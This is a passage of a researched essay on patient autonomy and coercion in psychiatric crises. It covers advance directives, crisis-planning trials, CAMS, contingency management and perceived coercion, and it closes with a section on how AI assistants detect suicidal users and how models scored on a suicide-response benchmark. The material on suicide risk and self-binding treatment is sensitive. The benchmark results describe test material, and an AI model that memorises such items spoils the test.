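People with psychosis usually have long periods when they can decide for themselves, and they can use that time to say what should happen in the next crisis. A joint crisis plan is a statement of preferences that a patient negotiates with their clinical team, normally with an outside facilitator's help. A psychiatric advance directive is the patient's own document, and in some places it has legal force. It can name a drug to avoid, a hospital to use or a person to call. A self-binding directive asks staff to treat the patient even if the patient refuses during the crisis.

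In an American study that Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published in 2006, most people who wrote an advance directive refused some medications, but nobody refused all treatment. Doctors sometimes fear that patients will use directives to do so.

In the first English trial of joint crisis plans, which had 160 patients, 13% of those with a plan went on to have compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those without one. A much larger trial, CRIMSON, did not reproduce this result. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, assigned 569 people with psychosis to a plan or to usual care. Hospitals compulsorily admitted 18% of the plan group and 20% of the usual-care group, which is no real difference. Patients with plans did report somewhat better relationships with their clinicians.

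Clinicians' lack of interest may explain the failure. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* reports that more than three quarters of the plan group, 221 people, completed a plan. But Thornicroft and colleagues found that some teams did the planning in routine meetings that paid little attention to what patients wanted. *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that the facilitator in the first trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while CRIMSON used less senior people whom the teams didn't know. This explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after the results were known. The first trial was also small, so its favourable result could have been due to chance.

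In a French trial, the facilitators were peer workers, people with their own experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, recruited 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year. Half could write a directive with a peer worker. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the group with usual care, so the program spared about one in every eight people offered a directive. The group offered directives also reported fewer symptoms and felt more in control of their lives.

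Most of the difference seems to have come from people who still needed a hospital but agreed to go. In the usual-care group, 79 people went into hospital, and all of them had at least one compulsory admission. In the directive group, 70 people went into hospital, but only 53 had a compulsory admission. Only 29 people in the directive group used their directive in a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. That hardly seems enough to explain the whole result, and some of the benefit probably came from talking over the last crisis with someone who had been through one themselves.

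The French trial was limited because everyone knew who was in which group, including the psychiatrists who might decide on compulsion. Patients also had to have capacity when they joined, so the results don't cover people who rarely regain it. But Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five earlier trials that also found a benefit, with advance statements cutting compulsory admissions by 25%. A newer English study, FINCH, was too small to add much evidence. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarizes mental health research, 74% of people offered crisis planning avoided another detention within a year, compared with 68% of those who weren't offered it.

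Several trials found less need for compulsion when people were asked what they wanted, but three trials of community orders, which add compulsion after discharge, found no reduction in readmissions.

### A self-binding directive in practice

Suppose Nadia recovers and writes a self-binding directive. She has noticed that each episode began with several nights of little sleep and then a stream of angry emails to her head teacher. If her sister and her psychiatrist both see these signs, she wants to go to hospital and restart the medication that worked last time, even if she objects at the time. She rules out one drug that made her stiff and restless. Her sister is to look after her bank cards, and the school is to hear only that she's unwell. The directive lapses after three weeks. Her psychiatrist confirms that she has capacity when she signs it.

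The following spring she sleeps very little for four nights and sends the emails. Her sister and the psychiatrist agree that the signs are there. Nadia says she has never felt better, tears up her copy, and explains that she wrote it when she was timid and worn out.

If she already believes in the plot again, she lacks capacity and someone else has to decide anyway. They can learn from the directive what she would want, including which drug to avoid, and have little reason to ignore it. But if she is only elated and irritable so far, she might pass all four tests, and a person with capacity can normally change her mind. A self-binding directive would make the most difference at this stage, because it would let others act before she got worse, but it is also hardest to justify then.

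The rule for weighing the two possible mistakes helps a little here. If wrongly overriding Nadia and wrongly going along with her would be equally bad, others should override her only if she more likely than not lacks capacity. Her directive arguably makes wrongly overriding her less bad, since she asked for it. If it makes that mistake half as bad, the required probability falls from one half to one third. Her list of warning signs also makes it more likely that her judgment is already slipping. Still, if a careful assessment finds that she clearly has capacity tonight, I think others should respect her refusal. Her sister can use the directive to argue with her, and the psychiatrist can see her again in the morning.

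Many people with bipolar disorder would disagree. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of the 565 people who explained their views on self-binding directives were in favor, and most of those said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. People who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical, but they know far better than most philosophers what it is like to face this decision both when well and when ill.

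### The earlier self and the present one

Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following the earlier self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that years earlier, while she had full capacity, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might get once she had dementia. He thought doctors should respect it and let her die. For Dworkin, autonomy is the right to shape one's life according to one's own convictions, and Margo could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Her earlier decision therefore stood, because she had made no later one that could replace it. He called this precedent autonomy.

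The lawyer Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this sacrifices a contented woman to a document she can't remember. People who sign directives often know little about the condition they are planning for, and doctors aren't required to inform them first. If life with dementia turns out to be better than they feared, they can't recognize this and change their minds. Many people also take life more or less as it comes, without trying to give it an overall shape. Dresser also drew on philosophical doubts about personal identity. If memory and character have changed enough, the woman who signed may have no more authority over the present patient than a stranger. Dresser concluded that doctors should look at what is good for the patient in front of them.

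I find Dresser more persuasive about Margo and Dworkin more persuasive about Nadia. Nadia has been psychotic three times, so she knows what she is planning for. Her earlier self will return, and in a few weeks she will be able to reread the directive and change it if she thinks it was a mistake. The treatment is also likely to help her as she is now, whereas Margo's document would end a life she was enjoying.

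But Dresser's objection still applies. The present Nadia will be frightened and held down, and having agreed to it last autumn won't comfort her much. Dresser criticized self-binding contracts in psychiatry in the 1980s, partly because they could let doctors confine people who didn't meet the usual legal tests. A directive that sets out how to avoid force, by naming who should talk to Nadia and what calms her down, would serve her both as she was last autumn and as she is now.

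Dworkin's argument also has to apply to refusals. Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, signed a document while she was well refusing all psychiatric medication. State law let a court override such documents for committed patients after a waiting period. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that this discriminated against people with mental illness, because the state didn't override other patients' directives in that way. If precedent autonomy justifies treating Nadia over her objections, it equally justifies leaving someone like Hargrave untreated, perhaps through months of psychosis. People who support self-binding directives only for requesting treatment are relying more on concern for the patient's welfare than on autonomy.

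### Advance choices in the Mental Health Act 2025

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 became law on October 30, 2025. It amends the 1983 Act and introduces "advance choice documents", in which people with capacity record what they would want if they later became ill enough for detention or compulsory treatment. Health services will have to tell people about these documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to consider them. A doctor will need a compelling reason to give medication that a patient has validly refused in advance. The Act also keeps community treatment orders, although a parliamentary committee had recommended abolishing them for most patients.

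Most of the Act didn't take effect when it became law. The government planned to revise the official code of practice first and expected the reforms to take about ten years. The sections on advance choices weren't among the few that took effect in the first months, and the older rules apply until ministers bring them into force. Under those rules, a valid advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy binds doctors except in an emergency, but doctors can still give antipsychotics to a detained patient who refused them in advance.

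Neither the old law nor the new one makes a self-binding directive enforceable. Nadia's document would give an English psychiatrist good evidence of what she wants, but the psychiatrist still couldn't detain her until she met the ordinary criteria.

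## Autonomy-supportive care during a crisis

Most people in crisis have not written an advance directive, so staff have to find out what they want during the crisis. Self-determination theory predicts that asking, explaining and offering choices will help even then. But most of its evidence comes from people who were not in crisis, and someone in withdrawal or several days into a manic episode may respond differently.

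### How CAMS works

The best-known method of working this way with suicidal people is the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), which the American psychologist David Jobes developed for university counseling centers. Clinicians mostly use it with outpatients, over about 4 to 12 sessions, and try to keep them out of hospital. They use the Suicide Status Form to guide every session.

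In the first session, as Holmström describes it, the clinician asks directly about suicidal thoughts and treats them as an understandable response to great pain. The clinician then explains what the form is for and asks permission to sit beside the patient, who takes the pen.

Suppose Ruth had gone to a clinic a month before her admission. She would have rated her psychological pain, stress, agitation, hopelessness and self-hate from 1 to 5, and then her overall risk of suicide. She would have written a few words about what causes each feeling and ranked the feelings by importance. Then she would have listed her reasons for living and for dying, and named the one thing that would stop her feeling suicidal.

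The clinician, still sitting next to Ruth, only then asks about suicide plans, past attempts and other known risks. Together they write a plan for getting through the worst hours and pick two problems to treat. In CAMS, these are "drivers", the things Ruth herself says make her want to die. One might be her belief that her family would be better off without her. The clinician may treat a driver with any suitable method, from medication to couples therapy. Later sessions begin with the same ratings and end with changes to the plan. Treatment finishes once the patient has managed any suicidal thoughts safely for three sessions in a row.

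CAMS clinicians acknowledge that the patient is considering suicide and ask them to give treatment a fair try first, for at least three months, rather than promise never to attempt suicide. According to Holmström, Jobes thinks that negotiating this delay is the most powerful thing a clinician can do for someone who can't imagine coping indefinitely. This approach fits the definition of autonomy support closely, since the clinician makes a request, gives a reason and lets the patient answer. But because hospital remains the last resort, a patient who refuses to wait may no longer get to decide, and an honest clinician would tell them so at the start.

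### What the CAMS trials found

*The effectiveness of the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS)* (Swift, Trusty and Penix, 2021) pooled nine studies of 749 patients, seven of them randomized trials. All nine compared CAMS with another active treatment, usually the clinic's usual care. Patients who had CAMS had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards (a standardized difference of 0.25, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.42). If scores follow a bell curve, the average CAMS patient did better than about 60% of the comparison patients. The effect on hope was much larger (0.88), but it came from only four studies, and its size varied widely among them.

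CAMS made no significant difference to suicide attempts (0.04, confidence interval −0.31 to 0.38). The interval is too wide to support Swift and colleagues' conclusion that CAMS and the other treatments prevented attempts about equally well. Attempts are so rare that data from 749 patients can't show much either way. A company that trains clinicians in CAMS funded the analysis, which is a reason for caution, although the studies Jobes took part in found smaller benefits than the others.

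The results look weaker for patients in more danger. *Reducing short term suicide risk after hospitalization* (Comtois, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 150 people who had just left hospital after a suicidal crisis to CAMS or usual care. Both groups improved over a year, and CAMS was no better on the main outcomes. *The use of CAMS and DBT to effectively treat patients* (Jobes and Rizvi, 2024) describes a trial of 62 students in which CAMS reduced suicidal thoughts more than usual care did. But students with several past attempts and features of borderline personality disorder responded better to usual care.

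*The Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality compared to enhanced treatment* (Santel, Neuner and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial on a German crisis ward in which 43 patients received CAMS and 45 received a similar number of ordinary therapy sessions. Suicidal thoughts declined about equally in both groups. CAMS patients rated their relationship with the therapist more highly. They were also less likely to attempt suicide in the four weeks after discharge, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05) and needs repeating in a bigger trial.

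CAMS is a good treatment for suicidal thoughts, but nobody has shown that it prevents attempts better than other decent care. The trials also provide little evidence about autonomy support on its own, because the comparison therapists presumably listened to their patients and offered them choices too. No trial has compared CAMS with deliberately controlling care, which would be unethical. The pooled results in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025) suggest that therapy may do more to prevent attempts when it starts by letting patients tell their own story of what led them to attempt suicide. Trials still need to compare therapy with and without this step directly.

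### Motivational interviewing for suicidal patients

Motivational interviewing is a counseling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing. Rather than arguing for change, the counselor asks questions that bring out the person's own reasons for it and reflects those reasons back. Britton, Williams and Conner (2008), in *Self-determination theory, motivational interviewing, and the treatment of clients*, proposed using it with people in acute suicidal crises, because most people who die by suicide have a mental disorder but comparatively few are in treatment.

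Motivational interviewing for people at risk of suicide is a sensible idea, but the results so far are disappointing. Grupp-Phelan, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment*, tested it on adolescents who had come to an emergency department for another reason and were found to be at risk of suicide. Those who had the interview were no more likely to start treatment than those who got a standard referral. Suicidal thoughts became less common in both groups, as *A rapid review of emergency department interventions for children and young people* also reports.

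A Dutch suicide prevention helpline tried motivational interviewing in its text chats. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) studied 756 visitors, some of whom chatted with counselors trained in this method and others with counselors using the helpline's usual one. Visitors felt somewhat less suicidal after a chat, and the two methods appeared to work about equally well. The researchers didn't assign visitors at random, and newly trained counselors may not have been very skilled yet.

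The method has also not reduced self-harm in people with both psychosis and a drug or alcohol problem. *Suicide prevention in schizophrenia spectrum disorders and psychosis* includes a British trial that offered 164 such patients a year of motivational interviewing combined with cognitive behavioral therapy. Their odds of self-harm were 1.38 times those of 163 patients who received usual care, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 2.96. None of this suggests that drawing out someone's own reasons is harmful. A single conversation may be too little, and ordinary good care may already include much of the method.

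### Motivation and retention in addiction treatment

People with addictions tend to stay in treatment longer when they have their own reasons for being there. In 1995 Richard Ryan, Robert Plant and Stephanie O'Malley asked patients entering an alcohol clinic why they had come. Patients who personally valued treatment attended more and dropped out less. Attendance was highest among patients who had strong reasons of their own and were also under outside pressure. Pressure did little for patients who saw no point in treatment.

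T. Cameron Wild and colleagues found something similar in 2006 among 300 people seeking treatment for substance use. Those who saw the goals of treatment as their own were more engaged, whereas being sent by a court made little difference. These studies can't show that motivation causes people to stay, since someone with a milder addiction may find it easier both to want treatment and to keep attending. But they suggest that a person under pressure can still have reasons they endorse. If Owen's sister says he can't live with her while he is using, and he also wants to be sober for his daughter, her ultimatum needn't weaken that desire.

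### Contingency management

Contingency management is harder to reconcile with the theory because it rewards people for abstaining. A patient gives regular urine samples and receives a voucher or a chance to win a prize for each one that is free of the drug. The reward usually grows with each consecutive negative sample and drops back after a positive or missed one.

Rewards work, at least while they last. In 2005 Nancy Petry and colleagues published a trial of 415 people who used stimulants, at eight American clinics. Half had ordinary counseling, and the other half had prize draws as well. In the prize group, 49% stayed for the full 12 weeks, compared with 35% of the others, and 19% were abstinent throughout, compared with 5%. In both groups, most of the samples patients handed in tested negative, so some of the benefit probably came from keeping people in treatment.

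Ainslie's discounting model helps explain why modest rewards can compete with a drug. When Owen has heroin at hand, he values it at 40 and his daughter's visit in four days at only 20. A voucher he gets the same day must be worth more than 20 to tip the balance. If he has to wait a day, its present value halves, so it must be worth more than 40, and if he has to wait four days, more than 100. In 2006 Jennifer Plebani Lussier and colleagues pooled trials of vouchers and found larger effects when clinics paid promptly, as the model predicts.

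The worry about such payments comes from self-determination theory itself. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that people who expected a reward for an interesting activity, such as solving puzzles, were less inclined to continue it once the rewards stopped. The reward had apparently made them feel that someone else was controlling what they did. *Self-determination theory in acute child and adolescent mental health inpatient care* notes that token economies, in which patients on a ward earn rewards for good behavior, have fallen out of favor. *The effect of financial incentives on patients’ motivation for treatment* raises the same concern about paying people with psychosis to take their medication, because they might stop when the payments end.

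Patients who were paid to stay off drugs don't seem to do worse after the payments end than patients who were never paid, which suggests that payment doesn't undermine their motivation. The benefit does fade, as it does with most addiction treatments. A 2021 meta-analysis of 23 trials by Meredith Ginley and colleagues found that, up to a year after the rewards ended, the odds of abstinence were still slightly higher in the groups that had been paid (1.22 times as high, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.44). An earlier meta-analysis of prize-based programs by Lois Benishek and colleagues found no remaining benefit at six months, but no clear harm either.

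Deci's team found that rewards didn't undermine motivation for dull tasks, where people had little interest to lose, and few people find abstaining from heroin interesting in itself. A program can also make its rewards feel less controlling if staff congratulate patients on a negative drug test, which supports their sense of competence, instead of using the test to catch them out. Participation is voluntary, and a voucher is an offer rather than a threat by Wertheimer's test, because a patient who fails to earn it is no worse off than before. The success of contingency management is therefore compatible with respecting people's choices, though it contradicts the cruder idea that external rewards are always bad for people.

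### Perceived support in eating disorders

For eating disorders, most of the evidence comes from asking patients how supported they felt. In 2014, Jolene van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues followed 84 women in a Belgian inpatient program. Patients who felt that staff, parents and fellow patients supported their autonomy were more motivated to change for their own reasons. Among patients with anorexia, those who were more motivated in this way gained more weight during treatment. In a 2017 Canadian study of adult outpatients, Howard Steiger and colleagues also linked therapists' support to patients' own motivation, and that motivation to improvement in symptoms.

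Other people's support may well help these patients recover, but recovery could just as easily lead patients to feel more supported. A patient who is starting to recover agrees with her therapist more often, so she has less reason to feel controlled. Staff can also give her more choice, such as where she eats, while they watch a sicker patient at every meal. An experiment could separate these explanations by training some teams in autonomy-supportive care and not others, and comparing all their patients.

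### The Dutch and American studies of psychosis

*Motivation, treatment engagement and psychosocial outcomes in outpatients with severe mental illness* (Jochems, Duivenvoorden and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory more directly in psychosis. The study included 294 Dutch outpatients with a psychotic or personality disorder and the 57 clinicians who treated them. Its model predicted that the more patients felt their clinicians supported their autonomy, the more competent and willing to be in treatment they would feel, and that they would then engage more and live better.

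The predicted links held for both kinds of disorder and at both time points. The model accounted for 18% to 36% of the differences in engagement, functioning and quality of life. But it fitted the data well only once the researchers added a direct link between feeling competent and the outcomes, one that didn't go through motivation. So for many of these patients, feeling able to manage may matter more than having the right reasons for coming.

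The patients were already taking part in a randomized trial in which one group of clinicians learned the theory's principles and used a short questionnaire to talk with patients about their motivation. A year later, these clinicians' patients were no more engaged than patients in the other group, and their functioning and quality of life were no better. The training may not have changed what the clinicians did. But even if the theory predicts which patients do well, applying it may not help other patients do better.

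In *Autonomy Support from Healthcare Professionals Improves Functioning in Early Psychosis*, Thai, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from an American trial on 404 people aged 15 to 40 who had recently had a first episode of psychosis. About half attended clinics that offered NAVIGATE, a program that combines medication, therapy, help for families and support in finding work or study. Its staff also learn to make decisions jointly with patients. The other clinics gave their usual care.

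NAVIGATE patients who felt more support after three months reported more hope and sense of control after six, and patients with more hope and control were functioning better after a year. This pattern didn't appear in usual care, but Thai and colleagues never tested whether the two groups differed from each other. The data don't justify their conclusion that programs like NAVIGATE improve functioning by this route. A patient who rated support one point higher on a seven-point scale could expect functioning only about 0.06 standard deviations better by this route, a tiny difference. Across both groups, support at three months had almost no correlation with functioning at a year (.04). The results for the second year were somewhat better, with a significant overall link between support and functioning in the NAVIGATE group.

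### Perceived coercion and fair treatment

Perceived coercion is probably the nearest thing psychiatric research has to a measure of frustrated autonomy. To find out what produces it, Charles Lidz and colleagues interviewed 157 patients soon after they entered hospital, as part of an American project called the MacArthur Coercion Study, and published the results in 1995. Patients felt much less coerced if they thought that the people involved had listened to them, taken their views seriously and acted out of real concern, which researchers call procedural justice. They felt more coerced if others had used threats or force, but not if others had tried to persuade them. Legal status mattered little once the researchers accounted for these factors, and even involuntary patients felt less coerced if they thought they had been treated fairly.

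An angry patient might describe everything about an admission as unfair, which would produce the same correlation between reported force or threats and feeling coerced. Lidz's team partly dealt with this problem in 1998 by reconstructing 171 admissions from hospital records and the accounts of patients, relatives and staff. Force and threats still predicted feeling coerced, and persuasion still didn't.

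Feeling coerced may also have consequences after discharge. In a 2020 analysis of data on about 900 American psychiatric patients, Jaclyn Jordan and Dale McNiel found that those who had felt more coerced at admission were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. As with the similar research that Emanuel and colleagues cite, the feeling may not be the cause, since patients who arrive hopeless and distrustful may be more likely both to feel coerced and to attempt suicide.

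The evidence on satisfaction is a little clearer. In 2010 Christina Katsakou and colleagues found that, among the 778 involuntary patients in Priebe's English study, those who felt less coerced were more satisfied with their treatment, while the amount of coercion in their records had no significant link with satisfaction. But in the South London study where most voluntary patients were unsure whether they could leave, feeling coerced didn't predict whether patients kept in touch with services afterwards. So one bad admission may drive some patients away from care for good, but this isn't a general rule.

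Hospitals could misuse these findings. If how coerced patients feel depends more on courtesy than on force, a hospital could lower its coercion scores by treating patients more politely while detaining just as many of them. Hempeler's example of a friendly nurse who waits with Alex in an ordinary doctor's room shows how easily this could happen. Listening to a patient is fair treatment only if what the patient says could change the decision.

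### Who the studies leave out

Nearly all of this research requires patients to give informed consent, so it mostly leaves out people who lack capacity. In the CAMS trial on the German ward, Santel and colleagues excluded anyone admitted against their will, anyone with acute psychotic symptoms in the past year, severely underweight patients with eating disorders, and anyone currently dependent on a substance. These exclusions were reasonable for a small first trial, but they would have ruled out Nadia and Owen, and Ruth once she was detained.

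The psychosis studies included people who were often very ill, but did not assess them at their worst moments. For *Testing the Integral Model of treatment motivation in outpatients* (Jochems et al., 2018), researchers approached outpatients and asked for signed consent. In the NAVIGATE trial, researchers stopped assessments while a participant was in hospital or jail and resumed them on release, so they have no ratings of autonomy support from the days when participants were most likely to be under compulsion.

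### Support inside a coercive measure

Raeburn, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Determination Theory* that one ward can support patients' needs in some ways and frustrate them in others. A locked door and a rule against phones frustrate autonomy, but a nurse on the same ward may explain the treatment plan and ask what the patient thinks of it. They also describe how coercion can lead to more coercion. A patient who expects to be controlled refuses to join in, and staff respond by taking away privileges, which confirms the patient's expectation. After this happens a few times, a patient may end up in seclusion over a dispute that started with a group activity.

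In 2006 Josie Geller and Suja Srikameswaran recommended that eating disorder teams limit the damage by deciding which rules are truly non-negotiable, such as going to hospital when a patient's life is in danger. They advised staff to have a good reason for each rule, tell patients about it beforehand, apply it consistently, and leave as much choice as possible around it. This is clinical advice, not a tested treatment, but it matches the MacArthur findings well.

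Randomized trials on wards suggest that staff can use less force without losing control. In Safewards, Len Bowers and colleagues assigned 31 English wards either to ten small changes in how staff dealt with patients or to a comparison program about staff health. The changes included having staff and patients agree on what they expected from each other and having nurses practice calming people down by talking. Conflict fell by about 15% relative to the comparison wards, and staff's use of restraint, seclusion and similar measures by about 26%. Both figures rely on staff reports. A smaller Finnish trial studied four secure wards for men with schizophrenia. The share of patient-days with seclusion, restraint or close room observation fell from 30% to 15% on the wards that tried to avoid force and from 25% to 19% on the others, and violence didn't increase.

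Keeping Ruth in hospital tonight takes away one choice but leaves her many others. Staff can tell her plainly that she can't leave, why, when they will review the decision and how she can challenge it. They can't honestly ask her to agree to stay as if she could refuse. They can still go through most of a CAMS session with her, since it doesn't require her to be free to go home. She can also decide who sits with her and whether she wants to talk.

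Staff have fewer ways to support a person's autonomy when they use physical force. If they hold Nadia down for an injection, she hasn't chosen it, however kindly they speak to her. They can still offer her the medication as a tablet first and, if they do hold her down, let go as soon as it is safe. The next day they can ask her what would have made it less frightening and write down her answer for next time.

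## How AI assistants recognize and answer people in crisis

The staff who hold Ruth in hospital can watch her face, read her notes and phone her family. If she had written to an AI assistant that night, it would have had only what she typed. An assistant can't use force, so most of the evidence on coercion doesn't apply to it directly. But it has to judge whether she is in danger, which is hard even for clinicians who can see her, and reply without making things worse.

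### How many people write to assistants in a crisis

The best estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so these rates amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rates. If the old rates still hold, about 1.35 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

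OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They are also based on what people wrote, without anyone examining them. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About one in 20 American adults say in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many of them will write to any service this popular.

Far more people want milder kinds of help. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) describes a national survey that found a similar result for mental health advice, with use most common between ages 18 and 21. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner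 and Rocher, 2026) cites a poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. About a quarter of those users gave long waits for other support as a reason.

### What an assistant can't see

A clinician who examines Owen can see that he is sweating and restless, and may guess that he is in withdrawal. Owen can easily hide these signs in a typed message. An assistant usually doesn't have the user's medical history either. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, calls earlier suicide attempts and self-injury the most reliable signs of future risk, and notes that most AI systems have no access to that history. An assistant can ask about it, but the user may not answer.

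Clinicians also learn a lot from relatives, as the emergency doctors in Pittsburgh did when someone's family had called the hotline. But a person in crisis may have told only an AI assistant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died.

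An assistant often can't be sure of a user's age. OpenAI places people in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers if they say they are under 18 or if its system estimates that they are, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Either method can be wrong, so a 15-year-old who says he is 20 may get the adult version.

People who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians may tell a chatbot. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than those who thought a person was operating it. Someone in danger may therefore tell an assistant first, even if a clinician knows more about their life.

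### How poorly anyone predicts suicide

Even if an assistant had all the information it lacks, it probably couldn't tell who will attempt suicide. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from five decades and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance, and that predictions hadn't improved over that time.

Clinicians' own judgment does little better. In 2019, Rohan Woodford and colleagues pooled eight studies in which clinicians had classified more than 22,000 patients as at high or low risk of harming themselves again. Of the patients who later did harm themselves, clinicians had rated only 31% as high risk. Among the patients they rated as high risk, 22% went on to harm themselves. Gregory Carter and colleagues found in 2017 that only about 5.5% of people classified as high risk on formal risk scales later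 died by suicide. In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical models built from health records and found that the figure was usually 1% or less.

Peart and colleagues cite British data on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. The figure is high partly because staff rate most patients as low risk, and more deaths can occur in a very large group at small risk than in a small group at higher risk.

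### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that only has to notice suicidal planning in messages, without predicting anything, still runs into trouble because so few users show it. Let p be the share of users who do. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of those users it flags, and let c be its specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. The share of alarms that are right is then

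s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

Suppose that 0.15% of users show suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates, and that a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, not measured from a real system. Among a million users, 1,500 show suicidal planning, and the detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct.

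Specificity matters most here. If it rose to 99.9%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and 57% of alarms would be correct. Checking single messages instead of whole users would make a larger share of alarms false, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About 4% of the original detector's alarms would then be correct.

OpenAI accepts that catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means tolerating some false alarms. But its published figure of 0.15% can't be a raw count from a detector like the one above, because the false alarms alone would be nearly seven times that figure. The company must either use a stricter detector or correct its count afterwards.

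Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alarm leads to. If the assistant only asks how the user is doing, being wrong about nine times in ten does very little harm. If an alarm could bring police to the door, the same error rate would be indefensible. A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and only 5% of the true ones, 72% of the remaining alarms would be right. This is a good reason to have trained people review a case before a user's chosen contact is told, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says they do. But reviewers who read the same messages as the assistant may misread the same joke or song lyric.

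### Statements, attempts and capacity

Even the 1,350 correct alarms identify only people whose messages show suicidal planning, and most of them won't die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first American suicide prevention center, who said that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nobody knows whether that rate applies here. If it did, about 50 of the 1,350 would die by suicide in that time, and the alarm wouldn't show which 50. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation.

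An assistant can easily recognize a warning sign if Ruth types that her family would be better off without her, but judging her capacity to make her own decision about treatment is a different task. The assistant would have to test the four abilities that clinicians assess, and one of them, appreciation, depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, Nadia might write calmly and fluently that her head teacher is having her watched. Some employers do monitor their staff, so this could be true, and an assistant can't check with the school.

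An assistant therefore has good reason to respond to what a user has said, but much weaker reason to conclude that the user will act on it or is unable to make their own decisions.

### Recognition and help in conversations about suicide

Models now recognize most open statements of suicidal intent and seldom reply with anything dangerous, but they are less consistent about what to do next. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages and, for each conversation, settled on a checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians reworded nearly nine tenths of its items. Three AI judges marked the replies and agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed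 with each other.

The median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted checklist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best, with 88.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to recognize the crisis. The median model passed 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those on calming the situation. Models did about equally well whether the user was having suicidal thoughts, making plans or already acting on them, although replies should ideally improve as the danger grows.

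In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians wanted. But when the researchers read 200 of these conversations, they found that the model had encouraged the user to contact some person or service in 94.5% of them. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in that sample, the model had given this encouragement earlier but didn't repeat it in the final reply, the only one the judges scored.

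Leaving out a crisis line referral may sometimes be right, since someone who has already seen the number twice could take a third mention as a brush-off. When Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies beside the clinicians' versions, the models usually chose their own and often gave reasons for leaving the referral out. The study can't settle who was right, and clinicians also disagree with each other. Those in the study barely agreed on whether they would send a given reply, and OpenAI's clinical advisers agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 71% therefore means that a model did most of what one clinician asked for, but it doesn't measure how often users would be safe.

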